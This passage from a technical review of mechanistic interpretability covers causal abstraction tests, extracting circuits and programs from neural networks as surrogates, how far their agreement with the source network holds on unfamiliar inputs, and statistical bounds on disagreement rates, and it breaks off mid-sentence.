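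Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second does, and then compares the two results. The test might go as follows:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on "AA BB". Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
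2. Run them on "AB CD". Neither pair matches, so the answer is again "yes". Record the algorithm's result for the first pair, and the network activations thought to store it.
3. Run "AA BB" again, but insert the recorded values. The algorithm now has "different" for the first pair and "same" for the second, so its answer is "no".

If the network's answer also changes to "no", it passes this test. Neither input gives "no" by itself, so the network can't pass just because the swap copies over a finished answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two agree:

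$$\Pr_{x,x'}\big[\,f(x;\, h \leftarrow h(x')) = g(x;\, v \leftarrow v(x'))\,\big].$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is the algorithm, $v$ is the intermediate value and $h$ is the set of activations thought to store $v$.

Finding $h$ is difficult because networks usually spread a value over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, which re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, some of which hold $v$. They train the map to make the swaps succeed, then measure accuracy on new swaps. In one network that had learned the task with two pairs, no sets of individual neurons corresponded to the algorithm's results, but rotating the coordinates was enough to find those results.

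### Several algorithms can pass

The test would be most useful if only one algorithm could pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether this was true of networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried just two algorithms for XOR, and both passed with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 places in the network.

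The researchers also tried finding circuits first and interpreting them afterwards. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each one's neurons as logic gates. Larger networks generally allowed more explanations, and networks that learned several functions at once allowed fewer. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so there are few chances to tell explanations apart. But they also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the final layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

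*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer's activations can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables. The result holds because a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce new activations that lead to the same answer.

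Sutter and colleagues trained complicated maps between an algorithm for the indirect-object task and Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Interchange accuracy still reached 100%, so the maps must have supplied the solution. Linear maps, which include rotations, came close to 100% only on the fully trained model. As the model trained, their accuracy roughly followed how well it did the task.

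### Replies to the non-uniqueness results

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and grant that a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. They describe a system that computes whether the first pair matches and then computes the final answer directly, without checking the second pair separately. One can still reconstruct the missing result, because the second pair matches exactly when the other two results agree. With a permissive map, this system therefore counts as implementing the natural algorithm, although few people would say that it solves the task that way.

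Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system does with new inputs. If a child really compares two relations, the same method should work when arrows replace one pair of shapes. A map that works only on the inputs used to find it can't be used to make such predictions. The complicated maps failed this requirement in at least one case, where Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, tested it on another and found low interchange accuracy. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task.

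Another reply is that uniqueness may not matter. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. The Pythia circuits fit this view well because they looked different but did the same job. The view is less reassuring when the explanations are different algorithms, since two algorithms can agree on every tested input and disagree on others, as the bracket counter and a proper bracket checker do.

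*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable. That hardly matters to someone who plans to run the algorithm instead of the network. They need a reason to expect the two to give the same answers on untested inputs. High interchange accuracy provides that reason only if the map is simple or has also worked on new kinds of input.

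### Running a circuit without its host

Even a circuit with a perfect score isn't yet a deployable program. Shi and colleagues write that a list of components and connections is "not sufficient to specify a runnable model". The remaining components still need inputs from the parts that were removed. During scoring, the ablated parts still supply these activations, but a standalone program has to get them from somewhere else.

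How hard this is depends on the type of ablation. If the score used activations from another prompt, the program would have to run the source network on a suitably altered version of every input, which defeats the purpose of replacing the network. Averages are easier because developers can calculate them once and store them as constants. But Wang and colleagues calculated theirs separately for each sentence template and token position, so the constants apply only to sentences built from those templates.

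A third option is to train the constants to keep the circuit's output close to the network's. The method for extracting D-RASP programs does this when it prunes connections, and the resulting programs can run on their own. When Zhang and colleagues used trained constants with the indirect-object circuit, the circuit matched almost all of the network's correct answers but only 10% of its mistakes.

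A standalone program built from the indirect-object circuit would need more than constants. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of GPT-2's attention heads, but the tests left all the MLPs running, and these hold about two-thirds of the weights in the network's layers. The circuit's description also restricts some heads to particular positions, such as the second occurrence of the repeated name. The researchers knew those positions because they had generated the sentences. A standalone program would first have to find the repeated name, which nearly solves the task, since the answer is the other name. Ignoring the positions avoids this problem, but Miller and colleagues got lower scores that way.

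Developers who want to deploy a circuit therefore need to set every missing input to a fixed value, run the circuit without the rest of the source network, and measure its agreement with that network again. Any formal guarantee for a circuit also has to state which values replace the missing inputs. Méloux and colleagues avoided the problem with their XOR circuits by deleting everything outside each circuit and testing the circuit as a standalone network. This was feasible because each original network had only a handful of neurons, and many of its circuits needed nothing from the deleted parts.

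## Does agreement survive inputs unlike those used for extraction?

Agreement often falls on off-distribution inputs, those drawn from a different distribution than the inputs used to extract and test the surrogate. In the most direct tests, simplified networks that matched their source almost perfectly on familiar inputs matched it clearly less well on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar inputs, some performed worse than the source and a few performed better.

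### Simplified networks on unfamiliar brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. Counting is not enough for this task, because the network has to close each bracket with the right type. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, and used three kinds of test string:

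- **Seen structures** repeat a pattern of opening and closing from the training data with different bracket types. For example, "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure.
- **Unseen structures** have new patterns but stay within the training depth.
- **Unseen depths** go beyond ten levels of nesting.

The networks were perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate on unseen depths. The first layer seems to compute how deeply each position is nested. An attention head in the second layer then looks for the most recent unmatched opening bracket at that depth. It compares a 32-number vector at the current position, the query, with a 32-number vector at each earlier position, the key.

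Friedman and colleagues simplified only this comparison and left the rest of the network running. The first method, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most across 1,000 training strings and discards the others. The second sorts the keys and queries into clusters and replaces each with the centre of its cluster. The third, one-hot attention, puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position and needs no data.

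With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the seen structures, so a test limited to those would have suggested that the other 28 dimensions hardly mattered. On unseen structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were almost all correct. Clustering produced the same kind of gap.

One-hot attention matched the original on seen and unseen structures but was slightly more accurate on unseen depths. A surrogate can therefore match the original on one kind of off-distribution input and differ from it on another.

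### What simplification throws away

When the simplified networks attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one. There is always an even number of symbols between an opening bracket and its partner, so whether a depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the keys and queries. The simplified networks kept this feature but blurred the finer differences between depths. On familiar strings, knowing whether the depth was odd or even was nearly always enough to find the right bracket.

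Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss. The first is that SVD and clustering were fitted to strings at most ten deep, so they could miss directions the network uses only for deeper strings. An eight-dimensional simplification failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original network still succeeded. Fitting to more varied strings might fix this.

The second reason, which is harder to fix, is that SVD ranks directions by how much they vary, not by how much they affect the output. Suppose one feature is always 3 or −3 on the training data and another is 0.1 or −0.1. Dropping the second keeps 99.9% of the variance. If the second feature decides the answer on some rare kind of input, the surrogate will get that input wrong, and adding a few such inputs to the sample may not change the ranking.

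One-hot attention did better than the original for a different reason. On very deep strings, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention but spread too much over other brackets, which one-hot attention prevents.

The gap also appeared in a more realistic task. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified versions consistently agreed with it less for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java. Agreement was not visibly lower for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps predict which bracket comes next.

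The gap was small for whitespace and keywords but larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying a single head to 16 dimensions cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to be an induction head, the copying mechanism that the D-RASP method recovered as a short program from small transformers. Simplification therefore did the most damage to the step in this network that looks most like an algorithm.

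Some shifts did not reduce agreement. Friedman and colleagues studied a network trained to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. It saw the verb "jump" only by itself during training, and they then tested it on longer instructions containing "jump". The simplified versions matched the network as well as they did on inputs like those in training, probably because such networks represent "jump" much like the other verbs. Agreement fell slightly when the test sequences were longer than those in training.

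All these networks were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues point out that a surrogate that replaces every component at once could diverge further from the original network.

### Better than the source, but still unfaithful

A surrogate that does better than its source on new inputs has low fidelity there, as does one that does worse. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found an example in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. The circuit is supposed to discard the repeated name and output the other one. The researchers inserted "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives away a drink, so that both names were repeated. The published algorithm gives no answer for this prompt. In another version, "Mary" appeared three times.

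| Prompt | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The network still chose "Mary" in most cases, but by a shrinking margin. The circuit's margin hardly changed.

The circuit scored better because of the ablation used to test it. The circuit includes heads that detect repeated names, but its description lets them receive real input only from the second "John". Averages replace their input from all other positions, including the repeated "Mary". The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", which happens to be the wrong answer on every prompt. In the full network, one of the main heads involved divides its attention between the two repeated names. A program wouldn't have the circuit's advantage unless someone marked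 the second "John" for it.

If there is a specification, developers can check the extracted algorithm against it and ignore the network's mistakes. Without one, they can't tell from the agreement rate whether a disagreement on an unfamiliar input is an improvement or a new error, so even a real improvement may not be safe to accept.

Fidelity also matters when other parts of a system depend on how the network behaves. For example, an operator might send a case to a person whenever the network barely prefers one answer. On the prompts with three Marys, the circuit's margin was 2.6 times the network's, so a surrogate like the circuit would send far fewer cases for review. Safety tests of the network would also provide little evidence about the surrogate on inputs where the two differ.

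### Do programs generalise better than networks?

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) revisited the experiments of four earlier studies and found that much of the advantage of programs over neural networks came from how the researchers had trained the networks. This weakens one argument for replacing a network with a program, which is that programs should cope better with new situations. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) repeats that argument for controllers written as programs, citing studies from 2020 and 2021.

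Two of the four studies used a car-racing simulator called TORCS. In one of them, a search produced short programs by imitating a trained network with DAgger and then adjusting them to earn more reward. The programs completed laps on four tracks they had never seen, while the networks crashed on all four. But the networks also drove faster. On the easier training track, their lap time was 54 seconds, compared with 61 for the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped with sharper bends simply because they were slower. The reward at each moment was

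$$\beta\,V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 makes speed worth less relative to staying on course.

Networks trained with the lower value took 77 seconds per lap on the easier training track, but only 13 of 30 learned to complete it. Of those 13, 76% also completed one unseen track and 69% completed the other. Only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete the harder training track, but all four also completed both of its unseen tracks and were still faster than the programs. Networks can therefore generalise here, although the training was unreliable. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that faster programs, had the search found them, would also have failed on new tracks.

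The third study used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Programs could check only whether the neighbouring cells were clear and whether there was a marker on the robot's own cell. One of the original networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same limited view as the programs, plus the robot's last action. All of them trained on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells. These are their average scores, out of 1, on grids of 100×100:

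| Task | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with the limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A robot that sees only its surroundings can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A network given the whole grid can learn patterns that hold only on small maps. The programs' advantage over the earlier network therefore seems to have come largely from the difference in their inputs.

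The fourth study, on leaving a parking space, had less clear results. The gap between the parked cars was narrower in the tests than in training. Two of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions in both training and the tests. Six of 15 networks did so in training, but none did in the tests. The networks' average success rate in the tests was still slightly higher, at 18% compared with 16% for the programs.

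Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to do better than networks on tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which networks struggle to learn. They designed a sparse maze where following a wall is not enough and the robot has to remember where it has been. Their recurrent network scored 0.09 on 20×20 mazes and 0.11 on 100×100 mazes. A language model that wrote and improved programs found breadth-first search after 21 rounds, and this program scored 1.00 on both sizes. However, the robot is supposed to sense only the cells around it, while the winning program reads all the walls and the goal's location directly from the simulator. By their own argument about Karel, this difference in information could explain part of the result. Their expectation may well be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

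An extracted program can generalise better than the network it imitates by behaving differently from it, which lowers fidelity. The racing programs finished tracks on which the kind of network they imitated crashed, so they performed better on those tracks but did not match the network's behaviour. A program that uses fewer inputs than the network also can't respond to the information it leaves out. This helps when that information is a distraction, but if the network uses it correctly, the program will make new mistakes.

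### Does a shared mechanism justify extrapolation?

If the surrogate works by the same steps as the network, there seems to be good reason to expect them to agree on new inputs too. To see what this argument assumes, suppose the network's logits on input $x$ can be written as

$$z_f(x) = m(x) + r(x),$$

where $m$ is the contribution of the known mechanism and $r$ is everything else. The surrogate computes $m$. On the inputs used for extraction, $r$ is close to zero. The two will agree on a new input if the network still uses the same mechanism there and if $r$ is still small compared with the lead of the top logit. Real networks rarely divide so neatly, but the argument needs something like both conditions. Tests on familiar inputs, including interchange interventions, can confirm them only for those inputs.

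Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *Position*. An explanation that identifies a real mechanism should also predict the network's behaviour on inputs changed so that the mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts fail. Some general evidence links mechanisms to extrapolation, since the transformers that stayed accurate on longer inputs were mostly also the ones that D-RASP could turn into programs. More direct tests give mixed results.

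**The mechanism can change with the input.** Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to connect Ann with pie. Earlier studies of lists with two or three such pairs found that models do this by position. The model locates pie in the second clause, then retrieves the person from that clause. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on longer lists.

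They used interchange interventions in which each possible mechanism would produce a different answer. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied activations from the second prompt into a run on the first. If the activations carry a position, the model should output "jam", the second item in the first list. If they carry the name in the question, it should output "ale", Ann's item in the first list. If they point directly to the second prompt's answer, it should output "pie".

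With 20 groups of items, position still controlled the answer for the first and last groups in one of the smaller models. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour and the other two mechanisms accounted for much of the rest, so the explanation based on short lists was incomplete. An account that combined all three mechanisms matched the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement, and it continued to work on much longer inputs with ordinary text between the items.

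On an unaltered list, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. A program that looked up positions exactly would therefore match the model wherever the model was right, even though the model works differently. But it wouldn't reproduce the model's errors on long lists. A surrogate that copied only the model's imprecise positional mechanism would make errors that the model avoids by using the other two.

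In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and extracted a circuit from each. They then tested 136 pairs of variants across three language models to see whether the circuit from one variant was about as faithful on the second variant as the second variant's own circuit. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

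One circuit was extracted from prompts that list the contents of several boxes and ask about the first item. It scored 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item, where 1 means a full match with the model's average logit difference. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence always transferred in both directions, which is consistent with the earlier finding that copying circuits for rare and common words perform the same function.

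Extracting a circuit from more varied inputs can help it cover more cases, but it can also hide how many mechanisms are involved. For Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit extracted from an equal mixture of additions and box questions scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on box questions. The circuits extracted from each task alone scored 0.12 or less on the other task, and the mixed circuit contained parts of both. A high score across several kinds of input therefore doesn't establish that one mechanism handles them all, or that the circuit will handle a new kind.

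Excluding components whose role is unstable can also make a circuit less sensitive to the choice of data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers. When circuits were extracted again from unusual images of the same objects, its circuits usually kept more of their original components than those from ordinary methods did. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous images, where results varied widely for both. This overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't measure whether the outputs agree.

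**Other mechanisms can stay inactive during testing.** Li and colleagues trained 270 bracket classifiers. A small group of them accepts strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting, as long as the string starts with an opening bracket. These networks can't be using that rule on ordinary data, because it would mislabel half of the unbalanced strings. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of strings they were trained on. A surrogate extracted from ordinary strings would miss the rule.

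The leftover rule governed only one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights. All the one-layer networks trained with it counted brackets instead. This suggests training choices can remove some dormant mechanisms, though it is unclear whether this would work in a large model.

Ablation on familiar data can also make an important component look dispensable. When Li and colleagues made every attention head attend equally to all earlier positions, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on the other strings was substantial, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), removing one attention head reduced accuracy on a rule held out of training from 69% to 47%, but reduced accuracy on the rules seen in training by only 1.7 percentage points. An extraction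 method that prunes components with little effect on familiar inputs could easily remove that head, and the surrogate would lose much of the network's ability to generalise.

### Checking the mechanism on each new input

Evidence from inside a network can still help predict what it will do. Li and colleagues found that networks with attention heads that track nesting on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar ones. But disabling the most common type of these heads made the networks follow the rule better, so the presence of those heads predicted rule-following without helping to produce it. A program built around them could therefore have the wrong mechanism even if the network did follow the rule.

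Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide the best evidence that a known mechanism is useful under such shifts. They don't assume that the mechanism carries over, but test for it on each new input. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price falls between two limits, and one of the shifts replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The procedure is as follows:

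1. On familiar prompts, find the activations that hold the key intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record its answer and those activations.
3. Insert the activations into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Check how strongly these runs now favour the answer the model gave to the new prompt. If they favour it consistently, the known mechanism probably produced that answer.

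Jing Huang and colleagues used this check to predict whether the model's answers were correct. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The check improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on internal features chosen without knowing what they do. *Inside-Out* applies a similar idea to image models, using their circuits to choose a model for new data and to monitor it after deployment without correct labels.

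These results suggest that if the mechanism a surrogate was built from is active in the original network on a particular input, that is a reason to trust the surrogate on that input. This is a narrower claim than that a shared mechanism leads to agreement on every input. But Huang's team predicted whether a model's answers would be correct, and did not test agreement with a surrogate. Their check also needs the original network's activations, so it can't be used once the surrogate runs alone.

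## What can testing show about how often the two disagree?

While the original network is available, developers can run it and the extracted algorithm on the same inputs and count the disagreements. They don't need to know the correct answers, so the test requires little more than computing time. The count is good evidence about the average rate of disagreement on inputs like those tested. It is much weaker evidence about rare kinds of input, and no evidence about inputs the test could not have included.

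### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the two disagree on a share $p$ of inputs. A test of $n$ independent random inputs then finds no disagreement with probability $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence, we find the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

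If n tests find no disagreement, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 3,000 such tests, the rate could still be 0.1%, so a surrogate that handles a million calls a day could disagree with the source network 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one disagreement a day would take three million tests without a disagreement. If the tests find disagreements, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

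The 95% refers to the method. If the true disagreement rate is above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests will find no disagreements. Drug safety specialists use the same formula when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns them not to conclude that the drug never causes it.

The limit applies to the average over all inputs, so it can be much looser for a small group of them. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on about 0.9% of indirect-object prompts, so 3,000 random prompts would include only about 27 of its mistakes. Even if a surrogate matched all 27, it could still fail to copy roughly 10% of the network's mistakes overall. To lower that figure to 0.1%, developers would have to run the network on about 340,000 prompts to collect 3,000 mistakes.

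The tests also have to be independent. If 3,000 prompts are made by rewording 100 originals 30 times each, and the surrogate tends to fail on all versions of a prompt or none, they provide little more evidence than 100 independent prompts. The limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

The gap between testing and use is especially large for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. To predict rare behaviors from a small test, they estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful output, even if the model didn't produce one. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extend it to predict the highest probability among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to predict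 the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Developers might forecast disagreements in a similar way, by extrapolating from how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are. Jones and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't work for every surrogate. The bracket counter, for example, outputs only yes or no, so it provides no probabilities to extrapolate from.

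### When the inputs in use are different

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in testing and $Q(x)$ its probability in use. Let $d(x)$ be 1 if the surrogate and the source network disagree on $x$, and 0 otherwise. If no input is more than $r$ times likelier in use than in testing, then

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,d(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,d(x) \;\le\; r \sum_x P(x)\,d(x).$$

The rate of disagreement in use is therefore at most $r$ times the rate in testing. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) uses this step to bound how much a trained model's error can grow when its inputs change. With $r = 10$, the rate in use could still be as high as 1% after 3,000 tests with no disagreements, or 10,000 disagreements in a million calls.

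If an input can occur in use but never in testing, no value of $r$ is large enough. Tests of the bracket counter made by flipping one bracket in a balanced string will never include "())(". The surrogate might fail on every such input, so the limit has to include the whole share of use that falls outside the test. That share can be small. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an example in which training covers $n$ equally likely values and use covers the same values plus one more. The ratio is infinite for the extra value, but that value accounts for only 1 in $n+1$ of the inputs in use.

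Another example in the same paper involves ratios that are finite for every input but have no upper limit, as can happen with string lengths. Suppose the chance of continuing after each symbol is 90% for test strings and 95% for strings in use, giving average lengths of 9 and 19. Strings of 66 symbols or more make up just under 0.1% of test strings but 3.4% of strings in use. A surrogate that failed on all of them would still have about a 6% chance of passing 3,000 tests. Roughly doubling the average length therefore raises the rate of disagreement that a clean test might miss from 0.1% to more than 3%.

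Developers rarely know these ratios, and relying on estimates makes a system much harder to certify. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who wants a system to answer at least a given share of new inputs, with at most a given share of those answers wrong. They prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the ratio, no procedure can reliably certify every achievable target, however much data it has. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method issued 583 certificates when given the exact ratios and only 8 when using estimates. None of the certificates was wrong. They also tested the method on a real change of inputs, from one collection of reading questions to another based on news articles, and it did not certify the system.

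Liu and colleagues count wrong answers, but the same mathematics applies to disagreements. For a surrogate, it is usually simpler to avoid the problem by testing on a random sample of real inputs, which don't need labels. The sample can still become outdated if people start using the system differently.

### The worst cases of three circuits

An agreement rate doesn't show how large the disagreements are. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measures the KL divergence between a network's output and its circuit's output on individual prompts, and uses the high percentiles as well as the average to assess how bad the worst disagreements get.

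A sample can give an upper limit for a percentile in much the same way as for a rate. To find a value that the divergence stays below on at least 99% of inputs, draw $n$ random inputs, sort their divergences from lowest to highest, and take the $k$-th. This value is too low only if at least $k$ of the inputs came from the lower 99% of the distribution. The chance that it is high enough is therefore

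$$\Pr[\,\text{Binomial}(n,\,0.99) \le k-1\,].$$

These are some of the sample sizes that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated, with the value to take from each sample:

| Percentile | Confidence | Inputs needed | Value to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 59 | Largest |
| 99th | 95% | 1,049 | Sixth largest |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 31,236 | 16th largest |

The top row is the same calculation as for a clean test, since 3/59 is about 5%. The largest of 299 values gives a rough limit for the 99th percentile, but the sixth largest of 1,049 will usually be closer to the true percentile. No sample of this kind limits the maximum, because it may not include the worst input.

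The researchers tested the circuits for the indirect-object, docstring and greater-than tasks. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with those from another prompt. They drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and combined them in every possible way, giving a million pairs per circuit. These pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. As a cautious choice, the researchers therefore suggest treating them as 1,000 samples when calculating percentiles. They also ran a milder test with a million independently drawn pairs, in which the replacement prompt had to resemble the original. For the indirect-object task, for example, it had to mention the same place and object.

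| Circuit | Mean, any pair | 99th percentile, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, similar pair | Maximum, similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The indirect-object circuit did worst on an ordinary prompt in which Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives away a basketball. The network strongly favoured "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them". With similar pairs, the average divergence was much lower, but the circuit wrongly predicted the repeated name in all ten of the worst cases listed.

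Eight of the ten worst prompts mentioned a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the eight objects in the dataset. In the harsher test, kisses and necklaces also stood out when the researchers grouped all the pairs by object. They suspect that romantic objects such as these activate parts of the network outside the circuit, but had not found the mechanism. Romance can't be the whole explanation, since the basketball appears in four of the ten worst cases in the harsher test. A developer who tested only average fidelity would have had no reason to look at objects, because the published algorithm for this task doesn't use them.

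The greater-than circuit matched the network much more closely. Even in its ten worst cases, it had the same top choice as the network. It diverged most for years such as 1694, where only a few later years fit but the replacement prompt allowed almost any.

These results are relevant to replacement because they compare each circuit with its source network. But the divergences depend partly on the activations the researchers inserted, so a standalone surrogate could have different worst cases.

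### Searching for disagreements

If disagreements are rare, a search guided by the models' outputs can find them much faster than random sampling. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, used such a search on compressed image classifiers, which are meant to replace the original networks. One of these, a ResNet-20 with its weights stored at lower precision, disagreed with the original on only 62 of 10,000 test images.

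One testing method starts with an image that a network and its compressed version classify the same way, then alters it repeatedly. It favours changes that push the two outputs further apart or produce a new combination of outputs. It needs only the output probabilities, so it works even when developers can't see inside the compressed network. Across 21 pairs of networks, including some made by distillation, it found a disagreement from every starting image. This took about 25 queries and half a second on average, compared with more than 3,600 queries for an earlier method.

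The 0.62% and the 100% are both correct because they measure different things. The 0.62% is the disagreement rate on ordinary images, while the 100% from the search shows that an altered image on which the networks disagree is usually easy to find. The low rate is the better guide to everyday use if nobody tampers with the inputs, although it may not hold for unusual images. It gives little assurance that the networks will agree when someone might choose inputs to make them disagree.

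A counterexample also needs no statistics, because running both networks on it shows whether they disagree. Tian and colleagues used the counterexamples they found to train a small correction step, which removed up to 48% of the disagreements. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the networks may still disagree on inputs the search didn't cover.

### Perfect test scores and wrong programs

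In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied Transformer Programs, which are modified transformers designed for conversion to Python. They trained the models on nine small tasks and compared the models' answers with the specification. They did not measure how often a program agreed with a source network, but the weaknesses they found in accuracy tests can also affect fidelity tests.

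Tests that give partial credit can hide how often whole answers are wrong. The best program for listing tokens in order of frequency got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of whole answers. For addition, the figures were 75.12% and 2.73%.

Testing can also mislead if it uses the wrong version of the network. These networks settle on discrete options only at the end of training. One addition network got 90.50% of whole answers right while it was still blending several options at each step, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right. If the test inputs were comparable, the network was right and the program wrong on at least 76% of them, so the two agreed on at most 24%. By the end of training, the same network scored only 56.12%, so stopping at its best score during training would have been misleading.

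Accuracy scores usually don't show how often two systems agree, because systems with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues adjusted circuits to make mistakes as often as the full network, but this didn't consistently make the circuits give the same wrong answers as the network.

One program in Lee and colleagues' study was meant to replace each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. It got every answer right on its test sample, but a search with an SMT solver found that it failed on a list of seven 4s, which was within the lengths and symbols allowed in training. The program counted the 4s correctly but answered 6 at every position. Its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had 7 as an answer.

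Reading the code explained the failure immediately. Random testing would probably have missed it, because only one in 46,656 lists of seven values drawn from six symbols has the same value in every position.

### Checking every input

On a small enough domain, developers can avoid sampling altogether. Lee and colleagues' counting task has six symbols and lists of one to seven values, which gives

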